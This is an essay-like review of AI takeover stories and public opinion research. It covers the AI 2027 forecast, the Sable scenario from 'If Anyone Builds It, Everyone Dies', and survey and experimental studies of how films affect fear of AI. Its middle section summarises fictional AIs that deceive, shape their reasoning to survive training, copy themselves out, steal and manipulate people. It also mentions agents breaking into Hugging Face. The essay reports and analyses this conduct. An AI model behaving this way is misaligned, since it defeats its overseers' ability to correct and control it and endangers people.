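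The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then somewhat earlier in 2026. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. According to a reply in the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), evidence that would change the forecast includes a clear acceleration in METR's results, but good data on how much AI speeds up programmers would be even better.

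By August they had a method based on such data. They assumed that the speed-up from AI, minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that a company could do without human programmers when the speed-up reached 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the date is spring 2028. If the speed-up was only 1.2, a figure from the top of the range in a METR study, the excess starts at 0.2 and the date moves to spring 2029. METR believed that its study underestimated the effect. Their full model includes more factors than this simplified version.

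Kokotajlo calculated that automated programming would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 per cent of the story's pace, and in early 2028 at 60 per cent. He became slightly more confident because several methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since the same few people chose the numbers for each method. They admitted that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views, though they said they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

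A critic who thought the *AI 2027* forecast was "way off" posted a rival one, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). He expected that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. *AI 2027* had invited such disagreement and offered prizes for alternative scenarios.

This grading is weak evidence about whether an AI will take over, because the forecast is easiest to check on the subjects that matter least to its ending. Revenue and test scores could match the story month by month even if the real counterpart of Agent-4 turns out to be honest, or if people can read its thinking well enough to catch it early. A reader commenting on another copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* similarly wrote that nobody can grade the claims about what AIs want until something goes badly wrong.

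The story form clarified the argument. AI 2027 had to explain why Agent-4 wouldn't simply escape, why the committee would vote to continue, and what the Chinese government would be doing in the meantime, and readers can reject any of those steps without rejecting the rest. But the form also made the argument seem more certain than it was, because AI 2027 presents its guesses about 2030 with the same confidence and specific dates as its extrapolations for 2025. Notes in boxes beside the text say that the forecast is much less certain after 2026, but people who heard the story secondhand probably never saw them.

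### Vance and other readers

The story spread quickly. The New York Times covered it when it came out. Less than two weeks later, on 15 April 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) brought it to listeners of a podcast on law and national security. That summer, a video retelling by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on AI risk, drew millions of views on YouTube, which means that many more people may have watched the story than read it. Some critics complained that it was free advertising for OpenAI, because investors would welcome a story in which OpenBrain was about to transform the world. The authors said they did not want to hype AI and hoped the story wouldn't come true.

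The most powerful known reader of AI 2027 is Vice President J. D. Vance, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Douthat, who had interviewed Kokotajlo, asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

Vance said this himself within weeks, so his case easily passes the first of the four tests, whether he knew the story. A decision that might pass the others is much harder to find. The obvious candidate is the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025, but Trump had ordered it in January, and officials had finished collecting public comments on it before the scenario appeared.

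The content fits only in places. The Action Plan recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems, which the scenario's authors would welcome, but its full title begins "Winning the Race". In the scenario, the race with China is the reason people keep using an AI they have been warned about. Nobody seems to have identified a line in the Action Plan that would have been different if Kokotajlo had stayed silent. Vance's answer to Douthat suggests that he took the rivalry with China at least as seriously as the danger from the AI, and a reader can draw that lesson from the same pages. (In the slowdown ending, an unnamed Vice President easily wins the 2028 election.)

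Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project. By then, the break-in at Hugging Face had given senators a separate reason to ask about AIs that escape control. The scenario had made Kokotajlo an obvious person to invite, and it drew enough attention to his group that Axios previewed its policy plan. These effects are real but much smaller than a change in the law.

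A failed prediction offers a little evidence about the wider public. The AI Futures Project had predicted how many Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem, and in August 2026 it called this its biggest error. The poll it had chosen in advance showed no rise, despite AI 2027's millions of views. The project thought that people were paying more attention to AI and that it had picked a poor measure.

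### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell their story in the second of three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A company called Galvanic has trained Sable, an AI that remembers what it learns, thinks better when it runs on more computers, and reasons in numbers that nobody can read, much like Agent-3. Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 specialised chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve famous mathematical problems.

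That night Sable also works out that it would get more of what it wants if its makers didn't control it. It knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever reasoning succeeds, so it arranges its thoughts so that its intentions will survive the training. Galvanic then releases Sable to customers, and copies of it start work in many companies. The copies help Sable get its files out and run in secret on computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It steals money and hires or manipulates people to act for it, as ELOPe and the Daemon do.

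Sable hesitates to build an AI smarter than itself, because it can't be sure the new AI would share its goals. To make people dependent on it in the meantime, it commissions a virus that seems mild but gives its victims cancer. Desperate for treatments and short of workers, governments and companies hand over more and more computing power and robots to AI. Sable eventually makes itself superintelligent, and humanity dies as Sable takes the earth's resources for its own purposes.

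Yudkowsky and Soares use a story because the argument before it is abstract. They explain why training may produce an AI with alien goals and why people would lose a conflict with it, but many readers will still wonder how a program could physically harm anyone, and the story of Sable gives one answer. Yudkowsky had complained in 2007 that people reasoned from *The Terminator* as if it had happened, so he knew readers might treat their story the same way. He and Soares therefore warn that the details are almost certainly wrong, and that a real superintelligence might use methods no human writer could think of.

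*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates hard predictions from easy ones. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but everyone knows that the ice will melt. Similarly, a beginner playing against a leading chess program can't predict its moves but can be sure of losing. The book treats human extinction by a superintelligence as an easy prediction, and the route taken by Sable, the AI in its story, as a hard one. The story is meant to show that at least one route exists, not to prove that an AI would want to take it.

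If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it hardly matters how unlikely Sable's particular route is. But people trust predictions that ice will melt or that a beginner will lose at chess because they have seen both happen many times. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. The confidence in the book's title has to come from the argument in its first part, and a reader unconvinced by that argument shouldn't be convinced by the story.

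The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it. In a Guardian review, David Shariatmadari praised its clarity but found its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche in the New York Times compared it to a Scientology manual. Jacob Aron in New Scientist found it very readable but thought its argument was fatally flawed.

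Several reviewers who already took AI risk seriously objected to Sable's sudden leap. Galvanic's new methods turn a useful product into a dangerous schemer almost overnight, before anyone has dealt with a slightly weaker version. The philosopher William MacAskill and Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, both argued that the book depends on such a leap without defending it. If AIs improve gradually instead, companies might catch clumsy schemers first and learn from them. Even Scott Alexander, who was largely sympathetic to the book, found the scenario one of its weaker parts, partly because of the leap.

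Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump. He argued that gradual progress would still leave people with one first attempt at controlling an AI that could defeat them, and that lessons from weaker AIs might not carry over. *AI 2027* partly supports him, because its AIs improve step by step, the safety team catches Agent-4 lying, and the committee in the race ending still votes to continue. The jump in Sable's story seems to have been a choice that made it shorter, and it let critics attack the plot when Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to defend the conclusion.

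The book's effect on policy is harder to trace than the forecast's. In October 2025, a month after the book came out, thousands of researchers and public figures signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The timing and content are consistent with the book's influence, but the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call, had already gathered signatures for a pause on the largest AI models in March 2023. Many of the signatories had also been warning about AI for years, so they didn't need the story about Sable to be convinced.

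## What surveys and experiments find about audiences

Researchers have asked thousands of people what they watch and how they feel about AI. Fear of AI is common and most people know the famous fictional AIs, but the link between watching films about AI and fearing it is weak in some surveys and absent in others. Very few researchers have run an experiment that could show whether the films cause the fear. A takeover story's effect is also hard to measure because people may already fear AI before they see it, as did many of those who signed the 2025 call against superintelligence.

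### What comes to mind first

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey of a representative sample of 1,936 American adults, who were asked what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Almost half gave a general answer about technology, most often "robots" or "computers". Only 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. Fifty-six people (about 3 per cent) wrote about AI taking over or ending the world, 35 (about 2 per cent) named the Terminator or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*.

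The Terminator came up far more often in the German poll, where 76 per cent named it, but that poll had asked for machines from films, books and comics. Someone can know the Terminator well and still think of their phone when asked about "artificial intelligence". However, Brewer and colleagues gave people a single text box, and many typed only a word or two, so some of those who typed "robots" may have been picturing the Terminator.

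People who mentioned a film were about as supportive of AI as otherwise similar people who didn't. Only 1 per cent of the sample both referred to science fiction and expressed a fear of AI getting out of control.

Another American survey from 2020 asked people to describe AI in one word and found the same figure of 11 per cent. Their answers included the friendly R2-D2 as well as HAL. Pintér (2026) reports that result in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the research, along with one from Italy, where researchers asked 422 young people what they associated with the word "robot". Fifteen per cent said "film" and 4 per cent said "science fiction".

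ChatGPT has probably changed these answers, because people who once had to take their examples of AI from films can now name a tool they use themselves. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* reports on three American focus groups about deepfakes, in which participants brought up ChatGPT more than any other example of AI. Three groups are a small sample, though, and the press was covering ChatGPT heavily at the time.

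People who mention a film don't necessarily believe it. Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger held 20 focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews in Britain about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér's summary of their 2008 report, people often mentioned science fiction ironically, or as shorthand for a conviction they already held. For example, someone who calls a genetically modified tomato "Frankenstein food" may mainly distrust the company that sells it.

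### Eight hopes and fears

Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal took the opposite approach in *"Scary Robots"* (2019), a survey of about a thousand people representative of the British population. They described eight common ideas about AI and asked how people felt about each. Cave and Dihal had found these ideas in fiction and other sources, and had arranged them as four hopes, each with a matching fear:

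| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| People live much longer, perhaps forever | They lose their identity |
| Nobody has to work | People become useless |
| AI fulfils people's desires | People grow apart from one another |
| AI gives its owners power over others | AI rebels |

The best-known ideas were about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight ideas, an easier life and a longer one, made people more excited than concerned. The other two hopes made people more concerned than excited. One of these was the hope of dominance, which doesn't involve AI rebelling, so some of the anxiety seems to be about what people would do with an obedient AI.

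Pintér takes the survey as a sign that familiar science-fiction images of AI cause more worry than hope. The survey shows that Britons disliked the idea of an uprising when a researcher described one to them, but it doesn't establish whether they had learned the idea from a film or expected it to happen. Most people would also say they were concerned about an asteroid hitting London, even if they didn't expect one to. The link between fiction and the fear of losing one's job to a machine is even less certain, since newspapers have been writing about such job losses for generations.

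### How closely viewing goes with fear

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a representative sample of 1,541 American adults in 2015. About 26 per cent reported moderate or high fear of AI and of robots that act on their own. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after Liang and Lee adjusted for demographic differences.

In *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*, Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) report a statistically significant but tiny correlation between viewing and fear. It was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in viewing are therefore associated with only 0.36 per cent of the variation in fear (the square of the correlation). If both measures followed a bell curve, about 52 per cent of the heavier half of viewers would be in the more fearful half of the sample, compared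 with 48 per cent of the lighter half.

Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022), in *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, asked about beliefs as well as feelings. They first held focus groups in which students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin watched clips from *Terminator 2*, *2001*, *Her* and other films and discussed whether worry about an apocalypse was justified. They used these discussions to write questions for an online survey, which 1,222 Americans, chosen to match the population on age, education and gender, answered in spring 2020. Most respondents were optimistic about AI, and most thought it could replace human jobs, but few thought it could feel emotion.

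Duan and colleagues report that respondents who got some of their information about AI from entertainment were "1.39 times more likely" to believe that AI could take their jobs, and give the same figure for the belief that it could be used for surveillance. Since Nader and colleagues had planned to calculate odds ratios, the number probably compares odds rather than percentages. If 60 per cent of other respondents thought AI could take their jobs, odds 1.39 times as high would mean that about 68 per cent of the entertainment group did. That difference is noticeable, but unemployment and surveillance are not the main subjects of apocalyptic films such as *The Terminator*.

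The survey also found that people who thought films and games portray AI realistically were more inclined to imagine apocalyptic robots, or AIs as emotional partners, than AIs that take jobs or spy on people. This is weak evidence that fiction shaped their views, because anyone who expects robots to turn on humanity will find *The Terminator* more realistic, whether or not the film gave them that expectation.

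In their first round of interviews, Brewer and colleagues found that people who watched a lot of science fiction supported AI about as much as people who watched little, after adjusting for other differences. People who followed technology news were more supportive. The researchers measured support with three questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and averaged the answers on a scale from 0 to 4. The average score was 2.53, slightly on the supportive side.

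Part of the disagreement with Liang and Lee may come from differences in the questions asked. Someone can fear a technology and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps because of that fear.

### People choose their films

Even a strong correlation between watching films about machine uprisings and worrying about AI would not show that the films cause the worry, because people who already worry may watch more of them. Suppose 400 of a town's 1,000 adults already worry about AI, and half of them watch many of these films, compared with a quarter of the other 600. Then 57% of frequent viewers would be worried, compared with 31% of everyone else, even if the films had never changed anyone's mind.

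| | Watch many of these films | Watch few | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already worried | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Not worried | 150 | 450 | 600 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
| Share worried | 57% | 31% | 40% |

A researcher who surveys this town will find that heavy viewers are nearly twice as likely to worry as light viewers. The films cause none of this difference, but adjusting for age, sex and education would not remove it.

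Self-selection can also hide a real effect. Heavy viewers of science fiction tend to be more supportive of some other new technologies, such as gene editing and therapeutic cloning, perhaps because people who like technology also like stories about it. Suppose that 30 per cent of science-fiction fans would worry about AI if they had never seen a film about it, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else. If the films then make another 10 per cent of the fans worry, both groups end up at 40 per cent, and a survey would show no link. The lack of a correlation in the first interviews by Brewer and colleagues therefore does not rule out an effect.

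Asking about "science fiction" in general creates another problem, because the answers don't separate viewers of *The Terminator* from viewers of *Star Trek*. Young and Carpenter surveyed Americans about autonomous weapons and found that viewers of frightening series opposed the weapons more than viewers of hopeful ones. The series may have influenced their views, or people who were already frightened may prefer frightening series.

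### The students in Jammu

Researchers could try to avoid these problems by asking people whether films influenced them. Negi, Negi and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Machines in Our Image*, asked students at the Central University of Jammu in northern India. In March 2025 they sent an online form by email and WhatsApp to departments with a total of 634 students, and 151 filled it in. Of these, 67.5 per cent agreed or strongly agreed that science-fiction films had a significant impact on their views of AI. The abstract describes these students as acknowledging the films as "a primary influence", but students who agreed had not ranked films against lectures, news or their own use of AI.

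The students' other answers make the number hard to take literally. Of the 151 students, 77 said they watched at most two science-fiction films a year, including 21 who said they never watched any. Only 74 said they watched more, so at least 28 of the 102 students who reported a significant impact watched two or fewer a year. Some may have watched more when they were younger, or remembered one film that made a strong impression. Others may have agreed with the statement because it sounded reasonable.

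People are often wrong about why they think what they think. In an experiment published in 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. A student in Jammu trying to work out how films affected his opinions has a harder task, because he would need to know what he would think if he had never seen them.

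The mistake can go either way. People who like to think of themselves as independent may deny a real influence, and there is much evidence that people believe the media affect others more than themselves. A figure higher or lower than 67.5 per cent would have been just as hard to interpret.

The question also didn't measure whether the films had made students more hopeful or more fearful about AI. Elsewhere, the students agreed more strongly that science-fiction films help people understand and adopt AI (an average of 3.62 out of 5) than that the films create fear (2.64). They worried more about unethical uses of AI than about losing control of it, even though their favourite Hollywood film about AI was *The Terminator*. So if the students are right about themselves, the films may have made many of them more hopeful.

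Two-thirds of the respondents studied computing, and people who enjoy science fiction were probably more willing to answer a survey about it. Negi and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend research that follows people over time.

### What a second interview can fix

Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same people twice in the United States. In September and October 2020, about six months after the first interviews, they questioned 1,205 of the original participants again. This let them test whether people who watched a lot of science fiction had changed their minds about AI more than people who watched little. In this comparison, someone who was equally worried in March and September does not count as evidence that the films increase worry.

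Science fiction viewing did not predict any significant change, but following technology news did. People who followed it nearly every day became more supportive of AI than people who rarely followed it, by about 0.3 points on the five-point scale.

For each step up in how often people watched science fiction, the estimated change in support was +0.02, with a standard error of 0.03. The heaviest viewers were three steps above the lightest, so the difference between them, allowing two standard errors either way, was probably between −0.12 and +0.24. A small effect in either direction is possible, but a large average effect over those six months is unlikely.

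Averages can hide groups that moved in opposite directions, and Brewer and colleagues found some signs of this. Among people who regularly followed technology news, their model predicted a score of 2.89 for science-fiction fans and 2.30 for people who never watched science fiction. But among fans, it predicted only 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues, compared with 2.65 for those who never did.

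The researchers suggest that news coverage helped fans to dismiss the menacing machines as exaggerated. Of 114 American news stories they examined from the period, 55 per cent presented AI as progress and 33 per cent as a danger out of control. Conversation may have had the opposite effect because frightening films are more fun to talk about. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers made no prediction about the direction of the conversation effect and explained it only after seeing it. Together, these combinations added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in people's attitudes that the model explained, and Brewer and colleagues warn against making too much of them.

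A repeated survey still can't rule out every other cause. The pandemic spread between the two interviews, and people who watched more television in lockdown may have differed from others in many ways. More than a third of the original sample did not take part the second time.

A more serious limitation is that the study can only detect changes that happened between the two interviews. Suppose a man saw *Terminator 2* at the age of 15 and has distrusted computers ever since. He will give the same wary answers in March and September, and the survey will record no effect. Cultivation is supposed to work over many years, so a six-month study of adults who grew up with these films is a weak test of it. To test it properly, researchers would have to start with children and follow them for decades.

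### What an experiment can fix

Experiments avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what each person sees. In an experiment published in 2021, James Bingaman and colleagues, including Brewer, gave Americans a text that presented AI either as a tool of progress or as a danger that could get out of control. Some people also saw pictures of menacing fictional machines, including Skynet and Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film, while others saw friendly helper robots. Support for AI was highest among those who got the hopeful text with the friendly robots and lowest among those who got the alarming text with the menacing machines.

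This is good evidence that a fictional image can change what people say about AI, at least when the accompanying text conveys the same message. Pintér concludes that science-fiction films could fundamentally influence whether the public accepts AI. That goes too far, because the participants only looked at pictures and answered immediately, so the effect may have been only priming.

In a study published in 2024, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini surveyed 128 engineering students who had watched science-fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Nearly half of the students thought a technological takeover was realistic. As Pintér points out, nobody knows what they had thought beforehand. They may already have believed this, and without a comparison group, the survey can't show whether the films changed their views.

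Research on another kind of disaster film suggests what a better study of AI takeover films might find. When *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film about sudden climate change, came out in 2004, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned British cinemagoers before and after they saw it. The viewers came out more concerned about climate change but less inclined to believe that it would cause extreme events like those in the film. If takeover films work the same way, they could make viewers more worried about AI but less inclined to think a takeover likely, so a film's measured effect could depend on which of the two a survey covered.

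A convincing experiment on how films affect views of AI would randomly assign people to watch either a film about an AI takeover or an equally tense thriller without AI. The thriller is necessary because any frightening film may leave people nervous for an evening. The researchers would wait a month for priming to wear off, then ask separately how worried people were about AI and how likely they thought a takeover was.

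Such an experiment would need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² people in each, where *p* is the share who worry. If about 40 per cent worry and the film adds five percentage points, each group needs about 1,500 people (16 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.05²). Persuading 3,000 people to watch a two-hour film and answer questions a month later is expensive. Having them read a headline is much cheaper, and researchers have run large experiments to test whether headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from nearer problems.

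Even the expensive version would share a limit with Young and Carpenter's experiment, since most participants would have known about killer robots for years.

### Two reviews that disagree

Duan et al. and Pintér both reviewed this research and came to different conclusions. Duan et al. write that negative portrayals of AI "significantly increase fear and anxiety", make people more sceptical and hold back the adoption of AI, especially among the young. They want more balanced media portrayals. Pintér, who covers English-language research published up to 2025, thinks science fiction gives people common references for discussing AI. He finds that its effect depends on context, including people's news habits and conversations, and that audiences often treat the stories critically.

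Duan and colleagues used a formal procedure for their review, in which they found 1,650 records in academic databases, read 202 studies in full and kept nine (they also give the number as eight). Despite this procedure, several of the nine contain no evidence about audiences. One is a philosophy book, although the review's rules excluded books. Another classifies more than 300 works by the hopes and fears in them, and a third analyzes 292 Chinese and American news articles about AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. The review cites this third study as evidence that young adults are especially open to influence, which an analysis of news articles can't show.

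It also cites a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics for the finding that 26 per cent of people reported heightened fear of robots and AI. Pintér attributes that figure to Liang and Lee, so Duan and colleagues seem to have counted one survey twice. They also left out the panel survey by Brewer and colleagues and the experiment by Bingaman and colleagues, though both had appeared in an academic journal during the years they searched. One reason may be that their search terms included phrases such as "Impact of Negative Stereotypes", which researchers who found no such impact have little reason to use.

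Duan and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. There they describe the results as mixed and most of the studies as of medium quality, and they call for more rigorous research. Pintér similarly complains that experiments are scarce and long-term studies are missing.

Pintér's conclusion fits the evidence better, but he describes the studies one after another and gives the strong ones little extra weight. He also calls the effect complex and many-layered, which may wrongly suggest that researchers have discovered a complicated influence. They have mostly found small or inconsistent correlations that might have several causes. An average effect close to zero, plus some chance results, would produce much the same pattern.

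If Duan and colleagues are right, friendlier films would make the public less afraid of AI. Kitzinger, whose work Pintér discusses, has argued that scientists blame science fiction for public fears to avoid answering them. Friendlier films would not reassure people who worry about AI because of their jobs or because they distrust the companies that build it.

### News, personal use and real incidents

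Opinion about AI has changed much faster than fiction about it. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out. It rose to 52 per cent by August 2023 and was still 50 per cent in June 2025.

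Films can't explain much of that jump. *Dead Reckoning* opened three weeks before the August 2023 poll, but it sold only about 16 million tickets in North America during its whole run, enough for roughly 6 per cent of American adults. Even if the film had changed every viewer's mind, it would account for less than half of the 14-point rise. In the same months, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and newspapers reported that leading AI researchers were warning of human extinction. Older films may have affected how people understood this news, but *The Terminator* was as familiar in 2021 as in 2023.

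If Brewer and colleagues are right that positive coverage made people who followed technology news more supportive of AI in 2020, following that news could make people more fearful when the coverage is full of warnings.

The effect of personal experience is less clear. Ulrike Bruckenberger and colleagues studied reactions to a real robot designed to move around a city, and found that films had given people both high expectations and vague fears of being replaced or enslaved. Pintér reports that people who met the robot adjusted their expectations and fears to match what they saw, which supports Hertling's belief that familiarity calms people.

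But according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve between 2024 and 2025, although more people were using AI. They rated the field worse than science in general or climate science, and worried most about unintended consequences. Chatbots that write fluent English may make HAL seem more plausible than he did in 1968, even though clumsy robots on pavements make the Terminator seem less so.

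All of these surveys took place before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the kind of event that could show whether a real incident affects people more than a film does. In August, the poll the AI Futures Project chose still showed no rise in the share of people naming AI as the country's most important problem. But respondents have to weigh AI against prices, crime and everything else, so they can become much more worried about it without changing their answer.

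Researchers could learn a lot by re-interviewing any panel that was asked about AI and its viewing habits before July. They could compare fans of takeover films with other people who had been equally worried beforehand. If the break-in alarmed the fans more, the films probably influenced how they understood the news. If both groups reacted alike, the news alone probably explains their reaction.

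## Whether apocalypse stories crowd out other concerns, and attempts to write different ones

Critics of apocalypse stories often object more to what the stories make people fear than to how much fear they cause. They argue that people who worry about Skynet are not worrying about the software that rejects their loan applications, and that legislators who share this worry will regulate the wrong thing. They add that AI companies benefit, because a product that could end the world sounds powerful. Researchers have tested the claim about the public, but the claims about governments and companies rest mostly on argument.

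### The charge of distraction

The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, made a fairly mild version of the charge in its 2018 report *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*. The report came out of four workshops, held with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, at which more than 150 researchers, journalists, politicians and others discussed stories about AI. It warns that "false fears may misdirect public debate". Talk of implausible humanoid robots could overshadow existing problems such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. A film can show a robot with a gun more easily than it can show a statistical model that rejects slightly too many applicants from one part of town.

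The participants also worried that policymakers who believed the stories, or who responded to voters who did, might spend years on unnecessary regulation or hold back a useful industry. But the Royal Society was summarising discussions, and it offered little evidence that any of this had happened. Its case study of nuclear power also suggests that frightening stories can do some good, since some participants thought visions of nuclear disaster had encouraged engineers to take safety seriously.

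The argument became angrier after ChatGPT came out. In March 2023 more than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking companies to pause work on the largest models, and other researchers objected that it neglected harms the industry was already causing. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collected the complaints on both sides. Critics said that people worried about extinction had "hijacked" the conversation and diverted money, students and officials from present problems. That June, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Wooldridge's complaint about the Terminator narrative is similar.

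Oldenburg and Papyshev worry instead about policy. In their reading, MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR all treat the future of AI as nearly fixed unless people adopt one drastic remedy, and this narrows the choices that governments consider. They would prefer officials to watch what AI systems do, record harms, compensate victims and revise the rules. They accept that this approach could come too late for a disaster that happens only once, and they leave open whether AI is that kind of danger.

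### How technology leaders read science fiction

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thought the apocalypse story appeals to people who run technology companies because it resembles how companies like theirs behave. In 2017 Elon Musk gave an interviewer the example of a strawberry-picking AI that keeps improving itself until it has covered the world in strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, answered that many companies already pursue a single goal whatever the damage, and that corporations, like Musk's AI, lack the insight to question their goals. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes his conclusion that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought their fear was probably sincere rather than a publicity trick.

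The Harvard historian Jill Lepore takes up this argument in her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), about rule by machines that corporations own. In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she said that Chiang was right and that robots would have no particular reason to act ruthlessly unless ruthless companies programmed them. According to *Rule by automation*, Szalai's (2026) review of the book, Lepore also accuses technology leaders of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". Musk has named *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* as the book that influenced him most, and Lepore reads it as an attack on imperialism, the very rich and unregulated capitalism.

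Lepore finds some of the old warnings "terrifyingly prescient", so her complaint doesn't fit well with the charge that apocalypse stories distract from other concerns. Her favourite is E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a woman lives alone in a room where a machine provides everything, and refuses to leave even when the machine breaks down. She wants technology leaders to take such stories more seriously and to read other writers, such as Octavia Butler and Ursula Le Guin.

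Szalai doubts that closer reading would save anyone, and she is probably right. A person can understand a warning and still build the machine, perhaps because he expects someone less careful to build it first. Musk and the other founders of OpenAI gave roughly this reason. Sam Altman, who runs the company, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky's work had been critical in the decision to start it. Altman may have been partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wants such companies to stop. If Altman was serious, Yudkowsky's warnings about AI helped create one of the companies he was warning about, though those warnings were essays rather than a film.

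Scott Alexander, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He wrote that fusion power plants resemble stars in many ways, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one. A superintelligence could likewise resemble a corporation and still be dangerous. Chiang may be right about why billionaires find the idea convincing, but it could be true even if their reasons for believing it are bad.

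The resemblance could make the danger worse, because a company that cares only about growth will probably train its AI to serve that goal and will be reluctant to turn off anything profitable. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued this in the socialist magazine Jacobin. In an extract, *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism*, he wrote that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so it might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

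### Whether the two worries compete

Dismissing the danger of an AI takeover as something out of a film, as many people do, is as weak an argument as believing in it because of a film. Jules Verne's readers would have been wrong to rule out electric submarines because they had read about one in a novel. Similarly, a film about escaping machines gave nobody evidence about whether OpenAI's agents would break into Hugging Face.

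The philosopher Huw Price answered Nature's editorial in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asking why people shouldn't care about both the near and the distant risks of AI, and about the connections between them. As his title suggests, he also thinks that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less evidence people should need before they look into it. Price helped found a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he isn't neutral, but his question is fair, because people can worry about more than one danger at a time.

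Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI systems already in use can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, software that spreads false rumours does some harm every day, and in a pandemic it could lead millions of people to refuse a vaccine. Fixing that software would therefore reduce both a present harm and an existential risk. Bristow and colleagues also found that the two groups of researchers support many of the same policies and share a low opinion of how seriously companies take their responsibilities.

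*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers separately each step in the claim that AI companies gain from apocalyptic talk. The talk would have to increase excitement about AI and investment in it, which would then have to draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and it may also explain the talk of extinction. The paper accepts that executives could distract people from current harms by resisting regulation and offering to regulate themselves. It finds less evidence that they do this by talking about extinction, since companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

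### The headline experiments

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of extinction make people less concerned about nearer problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once:

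- In February 2024 they recruited 3,000 Americans.
- In May they recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- In June they recruited 4,800 Americans, partly to see whether the earlier results would hold up.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

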